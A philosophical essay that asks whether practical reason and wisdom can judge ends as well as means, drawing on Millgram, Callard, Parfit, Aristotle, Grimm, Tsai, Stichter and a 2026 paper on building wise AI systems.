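Millgram compares pleasure with the conviction we feel when we see something for ourselves. If I open the refrigerator and see milk, I believe there is milk without inferring it from anything else. On his account, Michelle's pleasure is likewise an immediate judgment that what she is doing is desirable. Such judgments can be wrong, and Millgram gives the drug addict's pleasure as an example. But Michelle can reason from several of them to a general conclusion about what is worth doing.

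Millgram rejects the obvious redescription of the case, that Michelle wanted pleasure and discovered that trees provide it. He thinks this is like saying that the aim of an inquiry is to feel convinced. Suppose you notice that you always believe well-groomed young men with attaché cases. If you only wanted convictions, you could arrange to meet more of them. But once you knew why you believed them, you would find it hard to go on doing so. Millgram thinks pleasures also turn hollow once we realise they have nothing to do with whether their objects are any good. But Michelle can think about why she enjoys her work and go on enjoying it.

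This is a good argument about Michelle, but it fits simpler pleasures less well. Someone eating chocolate cake does seem to want the pleasure. Millgram has to say that the eater wants certain sensations, which the eater will find desirable when he has them, and Millgram admits that this is a little forced.

An instrumentalist could instead explain a change of mind by a more general desire. Suppose a woman wants a blender and decides, on reflection, to get a food processor. Perhaps she really wanted a glitzy kitchen appliance. If she then buys expensive spices instead, perhaps she wanted excitement in the kitchen. If this goes on, the instrumentalist ends up saying that she wanted happiness, which gives her no guidance until she works out what would make her happy. So we cannot save instrumentalism just by inventing a more general desire whenever someone changes her mind.

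On Fehige's view, people desire whatever they would be pleased to imagine fully, so Michelle may have wanted to revive trees all along and discovered this through the dying tree. He and Millgram disagree about whether her pleasure is evidence of anything beyond what she wants.

If I doubt there is milk in the refrigerator, I can ask someone else to look. We can't check so easily whether Michelle's work is desirable, because people enjoy different things. Millgram replies that we also disagree about some observations, and that different things are desirable for different people. Both points are reasonable, but the second brings Michelle's discovery close to "this suits me", which an instrumentalist can accept. A manager who had to humiliate a colleague, and found it thrilling, would also have the same kind of evidence that Michelle had. Millgram allows for other indications of what is desirable,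 so he can say that the manager's pleasure is misleading, but he would need one of those indications to show it.

In the interview *Practical Rationality and Division of Labor*, Millgram gives a separate argument that people probably have to learn new ends. A migrating bird can manage with a desire to fly south that switches on every autumn, because winter comes at the same time each year. People move between specialised kinds of work, some of which did not exist a generation earlier, so they cannot be born with the goals they will need. But we could have evolved to pick up useful ends without those ends being worth having in any sense beyond their usefulness.

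He also suggests that a person can learn with less commitment by first trying the parts of a large goal that are most likely to disappoint her. Someone who dreams of owning a restaurant could spend a few weeks washing dishes in one.

### Acting on a value one has only glimpsed

Michelle came across her new end by accident, but people also set out to acquire one. Callard calls this aspiration, and in her book of that name she discusses two students in a music class, whom Katsafanas (2019), in *Review of Agnes Callard, Aspiration*, calls Brad and Jane. Brad wants a good grade and doesn't mind whether he comes to appreciate music. Jane also wants a good grade, but she would refuse any way of getting one that didn't help her to value music for its own sake. She doesn't yet value it that way. She has to force herself through symphonies, sometimes with the promise of chocolate, and she can't say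 to her own satisfaction what she expects to get out of the class.

Callard's *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress* also describes less radical ways to make progress. A person may start living up to her values, or change herself because those values require it. For example, a man who already cares about his health might train himself to like vegetables. His values have not changed, whereas Jane is trying to acquire a new one. People usually acquire a new value gradually. Thomason's *Aspiration*, a review of Callard's book, reports her view that people who decide to become parents have typically spent some time imagining it and watching other people's children, and that the decision does not complete the change.

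Jane's reason for listening to a symphony is hard to state. If she said that music is valuable in itself, she would be pretending to love it more than she does. If she mentioned only the grade, she would sound like Brad. Callard concludes that Jane acts on a special kind of reason, which she calls proleptic. It combines something that appeals to Jane now with something that will move the person she is trying to become. Callard argues that an ordinary desire could not take the place of a proleptic reason, because it would explain why Jane tries to satisfy it but not why she tries to deepen it.

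Katsafanas doubts that we need a special kind of reason. He used to hate running, but he liked being outdoors, clearing his head and having a challenge, so he deliberately learned to enjoy it. Running became easier, he noticed more in it to like, and eventually he loved it for its own sake. He had ordinary reasons for every run, though those reasons changed over time. He also thinks Jane understands enough to act on, since she can say that music seems valuable, that people she respects love it, and that she wants to know why. Wolfson's *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* (2024) argues that the puzzle arises partly from Callard's restrictions on what can count as a reason, and that her aspirants have no actual desire to engage in their pursuits.

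Katsafanas seems right about why Jane goes to class. An instrumentalist can say that she wants to become someone who loves music and that the class is a means to this. But suppose she could take a pill that made her love any sound, even a vacuum cleaner's. The pill would make her love music for its own sake, but she would probably refuse to take it, because she wants to hear what is good in the music. The instrumentalist can add this to her desire, just as he could say that Ruth wanted to be a *good* friend, but he must then explain what Jane gets right when she succeeds.

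Callard thinks there has to be something for Jane to get right. According to the abstract of *Self-Creation and Responsibility*, a chapter of her book, we cannot learn what is not there, so nobody can aspire to a pursuit that turns out to have no value, such as becoming a gangster. But a young man who joins a gang may feel much as Jane does. He has glimpsed something splendid in the lives of older men he admires, he can't quite say what it is, and he puts up with dull errands in the hope of understanding it. Neither can tell from the feeling alone whether they are learning to appreciate something or only getting used to it. Callard's distinction between them assumes that some pursuits are valuable and others are not, whatever the people involved want, and an instrumentalist will ask her to defend that assumption.

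### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit tried to defend it with an example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagines a man who cares equally about pleasure and pain on every day of his future, except that he does not care at all about what he will feel on any future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone. The man chooses an agonising operation on a Tuesday over a mildly painful one on a Wednesday. He knows that it will hurt far more and that he is the one who will suffer. He has no superstitions about Tuesdays and knows that the days of the week are only a convention.

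Parfit thinks this preference is irrational. The man has not made a mistake about the facts or about what leads to what, so if Parfit is right, a pattern of concern can be irrational because of what the person cares about. Hume would have to say that the preference is merely strange.

Sharon Street's *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* replies that such a man could be perfectly coherent, though very unlike us. According to a critical blog post, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she distinguishes two readings of the example. On one, the man's preferences change at midnight, and on Tuesday he bitterly regrets what he arranged on Monday. Street points out that this man is effectively at war with himself, since his earlier selves plot to make his Tuesday self suffer.

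This makes the example a less direct test than it seemed. Suppose he has an appointment for Wednesday. On Monday he pays £100 to move it to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning, terrified, he pays another £100 to move it back. He has spent £200 and still has his original appointment. An instrumentalist can point out that his indifference makes him lose things he wants, so our sense that something has gone wrong may come from the conflict between his Monday and Tuesday preferences rather than the indifference itself.

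The conflict disappears if he still doesn't mind when he is on the operating table on Tuesday. But it is then doubtful that he is in agony, because minding seems to be part of agony. If he only has an odd sensation that doesn't bother him, choosing it is not irrational. He is also no longer the man Parfit described, who cares about Tuesday's pain when it arrives.

The post argues for a third reading, which seems possible. Suppose the man screams on Tuesday like anybody else, but whenever he can think, on Tuesday or any other day, he stands by his booking. His pain is real and his considered preferences never conflict. Many people would still say he is making a mistake. Street can answer that we are reacting to how different he is from us.

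If the last man in Parfit's example is irrational, rationality must require more than having attitudes that fit together, because his do. But the example does not establish that he is irrational. The main evidence is our reaction to him, which both sides can explain. Perhaps we see that agony is worth avoiding on any day of the week, or perhaps we react as we do because animals that ignored pain on one day in seven would have left fewer descendants. A defender of Parfit can reply that evolution may also have helped us to count, yet that doesn't make us doubt arithmetic.

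This disagreement belongs to a larger one about where reasons come from. Wallace and Kiesewetter cite Parfit as a realist, who thinks there are facts about our reasons for action that do not depend on our deliberations. They cite Street as a constructivist, who thinks there are genuine norms of practical reason, but that these bind a person because of how they relate to that person's own will. So Street can criticise the man's indifference only if it conflicts with something else he is committed to.

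Even if Parfit is right, his example supports only a limited kind of criticism. The man cares about his own pain on six days of the week and ignores it on the seventh, though he can't point to any difference that matters. We can accuse him of drawing an arbitrary line. Vera, who wants to be ill every day, draws no such line, and neither does the manager who wants a low average wait for its own sake. To show that either of them is mistaken, we would have to show that what they want is not worth wanting.

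## Whether the wise must have, or understand, good ends

Few people would call Vera wise, even if nobody could show her by reasoning that illness is not worth wanting. Wisdom may therefore require more of a person's ends than reason alone does. Three examples help show what it requires. Felix is a brilliant planner with wicked ends. Ellen has good ends, thanks to her parents, but cannot say why they are good. Leon knows which ends are good but pursues others.

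### Felix and the house

Felix wants his aunt's house. For three years he drives her to the doctor, encourages her quarrel with his cousins, and looks for a solicitor who asks few questions. He foresees every difficulty, and she signs the house over to him.

Aristotle would say that Felix is clever. In VI.12 he describes cleverness (*deinotes*) as the ability to find and carry out the means to any end one proposes. We praise this ability if the end is noble, but it is villainy if the end is bad (1144a24–27). He adds that practical wisdom requires cleverness but is not the same as it.

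Similarly, the vicious man of VI.9, who calculates correctly but brings on himself what *Book 6* calls "a great evil", does not count as deliberating well. Aristotle thinks that living well consists in virtuous activity, so Felix has damaged his own life by cheating his aunt. Felix would reply that his life is going well because he has a house. Someone who agrees with him can still deny that he is wise, but would have to say that wise people care about more than how their own lives go.

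Either way, Felix's case supports the claim that wisdom requires good ends, but not the claim that it requires judging them. If Felix had spent a year considering whether the house was worth betraying his aunt for, and decided that it was, he would have been no wiser. If instead his parents had brought him up to be fond of her, and he had used the same talents to keep her safe at home, we might call him wise even if he had never asked whether her safety was worth wanting.

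### Whether the devil could be wise

Whitcomb (2011), in *Wisdom*, doubts even that the wise need good ends. His example is Mephistopheles, the devil to whom Faust sells his soul. Mephistopheles gives Faust advice that he knows will lead to a bad life. Whitcomb infers that he must also know what advice would lead to a good one. So Mephistopheles knows how to live well, although he lives badly himself, and Whitcomb concludes that he is wise but evil. Whitcomb also appeals to the legend that the devil was once an angel. If he was wise then, and rebelled because his feelings changed and not because he forgot anything, it seems odd to say that he stopped being wise.

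The inference about Faust is weak, because many people know how to break a watch but not how to mend one. But Whitcomb could imagine a devil who knows both. The argument about the angel assumes that wisdom is only a kind of knowledge, which his opponents deny. Someone can stop being kind without forgetting anything, and the same might be true of wisdom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on wisdom agrees with his opponents, because if wisdom is among the highest human virtues, it seems incompatible with a deeply evil personality.

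The entry also warns against confusing wisdom with cleverness, which Whitcomb does not do. He says that knowing how to get whatever one wants is not enough for practical wisdom, because a person might have no idea what to get in order to live well. The wise must know that achieving certain sets of ends is enough for a good life, and know how to achieve them. Felix fails this test if he thinks the house was worth it. Mephistopheles passes only because he knows better, which makes him an extreme version of Leon. So Whitcomb doesn't require the wise to have good ends, but he does require them to know which ends are good.

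Ordinary opinion seems to be against Whitcomb. Grimm cites a survey in which North American students and adults named moral and spiritual leaders, such as Gandhi, Solomon and the Buddha, as wise, and mostly scientists, politicians and inventors as intelligent. Only Oprah Winfrey appeared on both lists. But the survey only shows what people think a typical wise person is like, and Whitcomb agrees that the wise are rarely wicked. Apart from Mephistopheles and perhaps Machiavelli, he can't think of anyone both wise and wicked. His explanation is that people who know how to live well will usually do so, just as people who know how to walk well seldom choose to walk badly.

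### Ellen and the point of having wisdom oneself

Ellen runs a bakery. She pays her suppliers on time, and most evenings she sits with a widowed neighbour. When her nephew asks why any of this matters, she says her mother always did the same.

Chapter 12 of *Book 6* opens with the puzzle of why someone like Ellen, who is already good, should need practical wisdom any more than a healthy person needs medicine. If wisdom is instead meant to help people become good, those who are already good have no use for it, and everyone else could obey someone who has it, just as we want to be healthy but go to a doctor instead of studying medicine (1143b28–33).

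Aristotle replies that practical wisdom would be worth having even if it produced nothing, because it is the excellence of one part of the soul. But he thinks it does produce something, since virtue gives us the right target and wisdom the right means. He adds that doing just things is different from being just, because people sometimes do what the law requires unwillingly, unknowingly or for an ulterior reason. A just person chooses just acts for their own sake (1144a13–20). The comparison with medicine fails here. A patient who takes the right pills on a doctor's orders recovers just as well as a doctor who takes them on her own judgment, but a person who visits a widower only because somebody told her to is not being kind.

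This answers the suggestion that we could simply obey the wise, but it does not show that Ellen lacks anything. She visits her neighbour because she doesn't want him to be lonely. Aristotle's comparison in VI.13 fits her better. He says that a naturally good disposition without understanding is like a strong body without sight, which falls heavily when it moves (1144b8–12). Ellen might, for example, lend money to every cousin who asks, including one who will spend it on drink.

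*Practical Skills and Practical Wisdom in Virtue* (Stichter, 2015) discusses Rosalind Hursthouse's example of this kind of failure. A child is drowning in a fast river. A well-meaning person jumps straight in, swims after the child and cannot keep up with the current. A practically wise person runs along the bank to get ahead of the child and then jumps in. Hursthouse also says that well-brought-up people start with conventional ideas of what courage or honesty requires. They learn better from exceptions, such as when someone they admire does what they would have called cowardly and then explains why.

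But both people at the river want to save the child, and one of them lacks experience. Experience could improve Ellen's judgment about her cousins without ever making her ask whether helping people is worthwhile. If, after forty years of it, she were nearly always right about which cousins to lend to but still could not say why her neighbour's loneliness matters, many people would call her wise.

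The encyclopedia entry's point that the wise must be able to advise others is a reason to hesitate before calling Ellen wise. She can tell a young baker to shut the shop early and go home to his children, but if he says he would rather have the money, she may have nothing to add. Someone who could explain what he was likely to regret would help him more. This seems to be a reason to call that person wiser than Ellen, but not to deny that Ellen is wise.

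A more serious worry is that Ellen was lucky in her mother. If her mother had been a thief, Ellen might have taken up thieving just as readily. People who plan to obey the wise face the same problem, because they first have to work out who is wise. Faust, for example, took advice from a devil, Mephistopheles. When two advisers want different things for us, we need some way to tell which of them has good ends, and an upbringing that never included such a disagreement may not have prepared us to do that. So it would be useful for Ellen to be able to judge ends. This doesn't show that she has to do it by reasoning, since she might quickly recognize that Mephistopheles had bad ends without being able to explain how she could tell.

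### Leon and the sage who takes heroin

Leon's friends ask him about their marriages and debts, and he gives them excellent advice. He has also left his own family and spends most of his money at the racecourse. He agrees with everyone who tells him he is wasting his life.

Robert Nozick would not call Leon wise, since he thought the word does not apply to someone who offers good advice but lives foolishly (quoted in Tsai 2023, *Wisdom as Knowing How to Live Well*). Whitcomb disagrees, and imagines a sage whom somebody forces into heroin addiction. Aristotle held that nobody can be both wise and incontinent (weak-willed), so he would have to say that the addiction destroys the sage's practical wisdom. Whitcomb finds this implausible. He makes the same point about his depressed man by arguing that if a life-saving drug had caused the depression, the doctor who prescribed it would not have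 had to list loss of wisdom among the risks.

We sympathise with these two partly because their failures are not their fault, whereas Leon goes to the races because he likes them. The encyclopedia entry says that knowing how to live well and refusing to try is deeply irrational, and that this seems incompatible with wisdom. Whitcomb could answer that a doctor who smokes is irrational too, but still knows medicine. The comparison isn't quite fair, because a doctor's knowledge is mainly for treating other people, while we expect the wise to use what they know in their own lives.

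Whitcomb's better argument against requiring the wise to live well is that bad luck could make every wise choice a person makes end in tragedy. But this shows only that the wise need not succeed in living well. They might still have to try, and Leon doesn't try.

People will probably go on disagreeing about whether Leon is wise. If he is, then judging ends correctly is enough for wisdom, but if he isn't, a wise person must also pursue good ends. Neither answer supports the view that the wise work out only the means, because Leon would be further from wisdom if he came to believe that the racecourse was the best place to spend a life.

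### Grimm's three kinds of knowledge

Grimm's account of wisdom has three conditions. A wise person must know:

1. what is good or important for well-being;
2. where she stands in relation to it;
3. a strategy for obtaining it.

Grimm describes a man called Smith who rightly believes that a loving marriage matters but wrongly believes that he has one, when his selfishness has been damaging his marriage for years. Smith has a good end but still looks foolish, because he doesn't see that he is failing to achieve it. Somebody who knew what mattered and knew that she lacked it, but had no idea how to get it, would not be wise either. The Stoics' strategy for contentment was to try not to desire anything beyond their control, and they practised by reminding themselves that health and reputation don't last.

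Only the first condition concerns the worth of ends. It requires knowledge, but Grimm does not say that a person must deliberate to get it. So Ellen can meet it if upbringing and experience can give her knowledge and not just lucky opinions.

Sharon Ryan thinks that Grimm asks for too much. She holds that the wise need rational beliefs, but that these may be false. The astronomer Ptolemy was wrong about the solar system, but he believed what the evidence of his time supported. Ryan would still call Confucius wise if he were trapped in a simulated world like the one in *The Matrix*. Grimm replies that Confucius would still know that friendship and fairness are important. But he would believe that he had friends when he had only computer code, so he would be badly wrong about where he stood. This reply works because the simulation doesn't affect whether Confucius meets the first condition,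 knowing what is important. The two accounts differ more sharply over someone who has thought carefully about what is worth pursuing and got it wrong, because only Ryan could call her wise.

Grimm deliberately leaves open what is good for people and whose well-being the wise must know about. He quotes the naturalist Jane Goodall, who praises indigenous peoples for considering how a decision would affect people seven generations ahead, and complains that the rest of us think about the next shareholders' meeting. A more thoughtful Felix might know that health and friendship would do more for his life than any house, and rob his aunt only because he can do so without risking either. If the wise need to know only what is good for themselves, this Felix could meet all three conditions. To exclude him, Grimm would have to say that the wise are also concerned with other people's well-being.

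Grimm also leaves Leon's case open. He thinks acting on one's knowledge is crucial to wisdom, but he is unsure whether anyone could meet all three conditions and still fail to act.

### Wisdom as a skill

If wisdom is knowing how to live well, it might be a skill, like knowing how to swim. Tsai (2022), in *Wisdom*, a short book, defends this view, and means that wisdom really is one kind of skill and does not merely resemble one. The abstract of Tsai's book gives four conditions for being wise:

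1. The person knows that "overall attitude success" contributes to well-being or constitutes it. Roughly, a life goes well to the extent that a person's attitudes, such as her aims, succeed when we take them all together.
2. She knows the best means to achieve well-being.
3. She is reliably successful at acting and living well, in light of what she knows.
4. She knows why she is successful.

The second condition corresponds to Grimm's third. The fourth counts against Ellen, who lives well but cannot explain it. The first goes further than Grimm by requiring the wise to hold a particular theory of well-being. The encyclopedia entry objects that expecting wise people to have such a worked-out theory is unrealistic and unnecessary. Ellen has none, and Socrates and Confucius presumably did not hold this one.

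The theory also has trouble with Felix, since wicked aims can succeed as well as good ones. Tsai's table of contents lists a section on achievements that are evil but good for the achiever, and another on whether wisdom rules out wickedness. A defender of the theory could stress the word "overall", since Felix may also want his cousins to trust him, and he will lose their trust through the theft. But a man who cared about little except property would not lose much that mattered to him.

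Leon raises a different problem for the skill theory. Stichter points out that a chess master who loses on purpose to win a bet is as skilled as ever, whereas someone who is cruel on purpose is less kind for it. Aristotle likewise says that a deliberate mistake is better than an accidental one in a craft, but worse in practical wisdom (1140b23–24). If wisdom were a skill like chess, Mephistopheles might be a master of living well who chooses to live badly, and Whitcomb would be right about him.

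Tsai's third condition rules this out by requiring success. The 2023 article supports this condition with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's view that knowing how to do something is a disposition shown in many different performances. On this view, someone who never lives well has no disposition to live well, and we have to look at much of a person's life before we credit them with that disposition. Mephistopheles would then not count as wise, but the sage might stay wise for some time after his first dose of heroin. Leon is harder to classify. Stichter reports research showing that experts lose their skills unless they keep practising, and Leon has kept practising how to advise people but has stopped practising how to live.

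### Whether experts can question their aims

Stichter raises a different objection, that the aim of a skill is "essentially fixed", whereas practical wisdom includes judging whether an aim is worth pursuing. In chess, for example, the aim is to win, and a player can be an expert without ever considering whether chess is worth playing.

One of his examples is an expert tennis player who comes across a car accident on her way to a match and stops to help, knowing that she will miss the match. Judging that saving lives matters more than tennis takes practical wisdom, but it doesn't make her any better at tennis. A more disturbing example is an expert torturer who is fully committed to torturing well. Practical wisdom would not make this person a better torturer, because a wise person would see that nobody should torture.

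Stichter thinks that virtues are moral skills, and that they also require practical wisdom because they concern how to live. Stichter (2023) approaches wisdom through psychologists' work on self-regulation, which covers setting goals as well as striving to reach them.

Tsai needs a different answer because, on Tsai's theory, wisdom is itself a skill. Tsai stated the difficulty in a 2020 article, *Phronesis and Techne*, which the encyclopedia entry quotes: a person with a practical skill "cannot deliberate about the end of the skill", and would not be required to even if she could. In the 2022 book, Tsai calls this the Deliberation Objection and replies that an expert in a field both can and should deliberate about the end she pursues.

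This is plausible if deliberating about an end includes specifying it. Suppose a surgeon's eighty-eight-year-old patient has a broken hip and wants above all to get back to his garden. One operation would give him the best chance of walking without a stick, but would keep him in hospital all summer. Another would have him outside in three weeks, but walking with a frame. The surgeon has to work out what would count as recovery for this man, and she would be a worse surgeon if she never thought about it. So experts can and should deliberate about their ends in this sense.

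But she has not asked whether recovery is worth wanting, and Stichter's examples are about that kind of question. An expert torturer may have to decide whether success means a true confession or just a signed one. Deciding this specifies the aim, which is different from asking whether to torture anyone. If Tsai means that experts should also ask whether their aim is worth pursuing, the torturer is a counterexample, because a torturer who never asks this is no less skilled.

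A defender of the skill theory could instead argue that wisdom also has a fixed aim, living well, and that the wise do not usually ask whether living well is worthwhile. When the tennis player stops at the accident, she is working out what living well requires of her in that situation. On this view, wisdom can be a skill with a given aim and still involve judging the aims of all other skills, because the wise have to decide whether tennis, medicine and torture belong in a good life. This seems the best way to reconcile the skill theory with Stichter's examples, but the wise still face the familiar difficulty of telling good versions of living well from bad ones.

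That affects how anyone could learn the skill. Stichter describes research on expertise in which people improve by deliberately working on a particular weakness and getting feedback, often over about ten thousand hours. A chess player finds out the same afternoon whether her new opening works. Critics of the skill theory say wisdom has no feedback like this. Tsai thinks their argument is less sound than it looks, and people do get feedback on how their lives are going. But much of it concerns means. Felix, for example, found out on the day his aunt signed that his plan had worked. Grimm mentions Tolstoy's Ivan Ilyich as someone whose priorities we judge to be wrong. Ivan Ilyich is a judge who wins promotions, furnishes a handsome apartment and moves in the right circles. He can see from each promotion that he is getting what he wants, but he doesn't seriously ask whether he has wanted the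 right things until he is dying.

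## Whether procedural accounts of wisdom leave ends unexamined

Procedural accounts define wisdom by how a person reasons, not by what the person values. A psychologist measuring Ivan Ilyich's wisdom could not easily mark his ends right or wrong, because people disagree about how much a promotion or a handsome apartment is worth. She could more easily check whether he admits what he doesn't know and listens to people who disagree with him. Grimm's account, by contrast, is substantive, because he requires the wise to know what is good.

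Procedural accounts are attractive partly because raters can score reasoning. In a typical test, researchers describe a dilemma, ask people to reflect on what to do next, and have raters judge the answers against a list of criteria. Two raters can agree that someone considered three points of view even if they disagree about which one is right. Engineers also need something definite to build. Igor Grossmann, a psychologist, argues in the University of Waterloo's *How to make wise AI systems* that breaking wisdom down into specific strategies gives them a "concrete roadmap".

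People with different values might also accept the same procedure. A monk and a stockbroker are unlikely to agree on a list of good ends, but both could agree that a wise person considers how things might go wrong.

A procedure that anyone can accept may also suit Felix, who spent three years getting hold of his aunt's house. The consistency axioms of decision theory are compatible with any goal, including Vera's goal of staying ill. We can test whether an account of wisdom is also compatible with any end by keeping the reasoning the same, replacing a good end with a trivial or harmful one, and checking whether any step would make the reasoner notice the problem.

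### Ron's election

*Imagining and building wise machines* (Johnson, Karimi and colleagues, 2026) describes wisdom as a set of abilities for solving intractable problems, which people cannot solve by analytic techniques such as optimisation. A problem may be intractable because it involves values that cannot be measured on one scale, because nobody can list the possible outcomes, or because finding the best answer would take too much computation.

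On their account, wise people use two kinds of strategies. Object-level strategies produce possible solutions, and include rules of thumb, stories about how a situation might develop, and formal methods such as a doctor's risk score. These strategies often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". People therefore also need metacognitive strategies, which are ways of managing their own thinking. They use these to get the information an object-level strategy needs, choose between conflicting strategies, and check that the result makes sense.

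Johnson and colleagues list six metacognitive strategies, and their example of Daphne, a leading cardiologist, illustrates four of them. Daphne realises that she doesn't understand a patient's symptoms (intellectual humility). She consults a junior colleague who knows the patient's history better (perspective seeking), considers whether the patient's unusual situation limits what the colleague can tell her (context adaptability), and adopts his view (epistemic deference). The other two strategies are scenario flexibility (considering the ways a situation could unfold) and viewpoint balancing (recognising and integrating conflicting interests).

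Now suppose that Daphne wants the patient dead and needs the death to look natural. She has just as much reason to admit the gaps in her knowledge, ask the colleague about the patient's history, consider whether his experience applies, and accept what he tells her. None of these four steps would make her give up on killing the patient.

The end is already open to question in another of their examples. Ron is a political consultant who draws up scenarios to make sure that his candidate wins. He imagines that the candidate has lost and considers what might have caused it. Johnson and colleagues present this as wise without mentioning what the candidate would do in office. Suppose he would close the town's only homeless shelter and sell the building to his brother. Ron could use all six strategies to win the election, or he could use them to ask whether he should be trying to win it:

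| Strategy | Used to win | Used to question the victory |
|---|---|---|
| Intellectual humility | Ron admits he can't tell how young people will vote | He admits he doesn't know whether his client would govern well |
| Scenario flexibility | He imagines losing and works out why | He imagines winning, and the shelter closing in January |
| Context adaptability | He sees that last year's slogans won't work this year | He sees that this client is unlike his previous ones |
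| Epistemic deference | He trusts a pollster over his own hunch | He trusts a social worker who says the residents have nowhere else to go |
| Perspective seeking | He asks undecided voters what worries them | He asks the residents what worries them |
| Viewpoint balancing | He finds a promise that shopkeepers and commuters can both accept | He weighs the residents' need for a bed against his client's ambition |

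The original example contains only the first kind of use. Ron can move on to the second, but he doesn't need to do so to count as wise.

The check on results looks more promising, because it is meant to catch absurd or catastrophic outcomes. Johnson and colleagues give the example of Willa, whose children are arguing about money. She advises them to compromise and put their relationship first, but she would question this advice if one child were taking advantage of the other. She would notice the bad result only because she already cares about fairness between her children. If Ron cares only about winning, he will see nothing wrong with the results, because the campaign is working.

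The account does apply wisdom to some questions about ends. Willa has to weigh money against a lifelong relationship, and Johnson and colleagues say that specifying a goal is a typical problem that needs wisdom. If Ron had a friend in the shelter, his loyalty to her would conflict with his loyalty to his client, and he would have to think about which mattered more. But when he has only one relevant end, the strategies give him no reason to examine it.

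A trivial end is even harder to detect than a harmful one. Suppose Gordon devotes his life to collecting a bar of soap from every hotel in Europe. He plans for strikes, admits that he knows little about Albanian hotels, and defers to experts on them. Ron might hear from the people his client would harm, but Gordon's collecting harms nobody. His sister may tell him he is wasting his life, but he can listen carefully, understand why she thinks so, and still go on collecting.

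### Strategies instead of "right" values

Johnson and colleagues apply their account to AI alignment, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the goals their users intend. They propose aligning AI with the right strategies "rather than the 'right' values". Their reasons are that people disagree about values, that values have changed a good deal even in recent history, and that building today's values into AI could hold back moral progress.

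These are good reasons for caution, but the proposal doesn't avoid values altogether. One strategy they suggest is a bias towards inaction, under which an AI system would not act if doing so risked harm according to one of several possibly conflicting human norms. This would stop a system from helping Ron if one of those norms condemned closing the shelter. But the strategy works because the norms already specify what counts as harm. If a system with this bias recognised only lost elections as harm, it would carry on with the campaign.

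Johnson and colleagues also want people and AI systems to let their values develop towards a shared reflective equilibrium, a state in which judgments about particular cases fit with general principles. Joan did something like this when she revised her wish to be independent. So they want ends to remain open to revision, but they hope that society will revise them over time, and Ron can be wise in their sense without having taken part.

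They qualify this in a box on wisdom and metacognition, where they write that metacognition is not the whole of wisdom and that concern for others and the common good is also central to most models of wisdom. One possible explanation they give is that even a selfish person may do best by putting the common good first, if she deals with the same people repeatedly or if other people care about her reputation.

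That explanation makes concern for others a means, so it fails when the people harmed can do nothing in return. Felix's aunt has only one house to sign over, and he can avoid her afterwards. If the shelter's residents can't vote and nobody listens to them, Ron loses nothing by ignoring them. If wisdom instead includes concern for the common good, Ron isn't wise, but the account is no longer purely procedural.

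In an earlier draft, Johnson and colleagues suggested that wise AI might be oriented towards the common good, as they think wise people are, and asked only briefly what would happen if its wisdom differed from ours. They repeat the suggestion in the published version but discuss the difference more fully, writing that AI and human wisdom "might sharply diverge", partly because human metacognition mostly serves to conserve limited mental effort, while machines may have far more computing power. Both versions list as an open question whether someone could use wise AI for malicious ends, and rightly so, because the six strategies do not settle it.

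### Whether wise reasoners cooperate more

Their evidence that wise people care about the common good comes largely from Grossmann, Brienza and Bobocel (2017), *Wise Deliberation Sustains Cooperation*. The paper reports three online experiments with a public goods game. Each player in a group of four has 40 cents and decides how much to put into a common pot. The experimenters double the pot and divide it equally. If everybody gives 40 cents, each player ends up with 80. If three people give everything and one gives nothing, the three end up with 60 cents each and the fourth with a dollar. A player gets back only half a cent for each cent she gives, so a selfish player gives nothing.

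In the first experiment, 634 people also recalled a conflict with a friend and rated how far they had, for example, considered the friend's perspective, admitted the limits of their knowledge, taken an outsider's view and looked for a compromise. The researchers told some players to decide within ten seconds and others to think for at least ten seconds, and gave the rest no instruction about time.

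Among the players who had to wait, those with higher wise-reasoning scores gave more (p = 0.002), but the relationship was not significant in the other two groups. The overall test of whether the relationship differed across the three groups narrowly missed significance (p = 0.055), though a comparison of the waiting group with the other two combined was significant (p = 0.019). Wise reasoners therefore seemed more generous only after taking time to think.

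The other two experiments tested one part of wise reasoning, looking at a decision from the outside, rather than comparing wiser people with less wise ones. In one, with 547 people, half thought about the game in the first person and half in the third person, using their own names. People who took longer gave less in the first-person group, but not significantly less in the third-person group. The last experiment, with 464 people, used a banner reading "bird's-eye view" or "here and now" and found a similar pattern. But telling people to wait had no significant direct effect on how much they gave.

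This is some evidence that wise reasoning, as Grossmann and colleagues measure it, leads people to give more weight to others, although the effects were small to moderate. Part of the result may be due to the questionnaire giving people credit for seeking compromise, which would pick out cooperative people, but the researchers found much the same pattern for each of the other aspects, including intellectual humility.

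The experiments don't show that wise reasoners would question a group's purpose, because in the game the money players contribute helps the others and harms nobody else. If four neighbours were deciding how much to pay towards harassing a fifth into moving away, the most cooperative one would do the most harm.

### The girl who wants to marry

The psychologist Paul Baltes and his colleagues in Berlin measured wisdom by asking people to think aloud about problems in life. In one problem, a 15-year-old girl wants to get married right away, and participants say what one should consider and do. Raters scored the answers on five criteria: knowledge of facts about life, knowledge of how to handle its problems, understanding of how circumstances change over a lifetime, awareness that people have different values and priorities, and recognition of uncertainty.

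In the sample low-scoring answer, the speaker says that marrying at fifteen would be utterly wrong, that supporting the girl would be irresponsible and that the whole idea is crazy. In the high-scoring answer, the speaker agrees that marriage at that age is generally not a good thing, but thinks of exceptions. The girl might be terminally ill, have just lost her parents, or live in another culture or period. The speaker also considers her feelings and how best to talk to her.

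The scoring doesn't necessarily favour people who refuse to judge ends, even though the low scorer condemns the marriage and the high scorer does not. The low scorer has hardly judged this girl's end, since he would say the same about any other girl, even a dying one who wants to marry her boyfriend. The high scorer asks questions whose answers might show whether this particular marriage is a good idea. And knowing that people have different values doesn't mean thinking that all values are equally good.

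Suppose the man the girl wants to marry is forty and her father owes him money. The father brings in a matchmaker, who stands to earn a fee. The matchmaker could give the high-scoring answer almost word for word, saying that fifteen is usually too young, that there are special circumstances here, that other cultures see these things differently, and that one must speak to the girl gently. His reason for speaking gently would be to keep her from changing her mind. Raters who saw only his answer could not tell that he was promoting the marriage. The low scorer's answer was crude, but he would have been right about this marriage.

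A better answer would include asking who gains from the marriage. Someone with the high scorer's habits is more likely to ask this than someone who dismisses the idea at once, so the criteria allow people to examine the end and may even encourage it. But a person can meet the criteria without reaching a view about whether the girl should marry. Baltes and his colleagues describe wisdom more broadly than they score it, as directing knowledge towards excellence in both mind and virtue. The matchmaker would not fit that description, but the raters would need to know what he was trying to do to see why.

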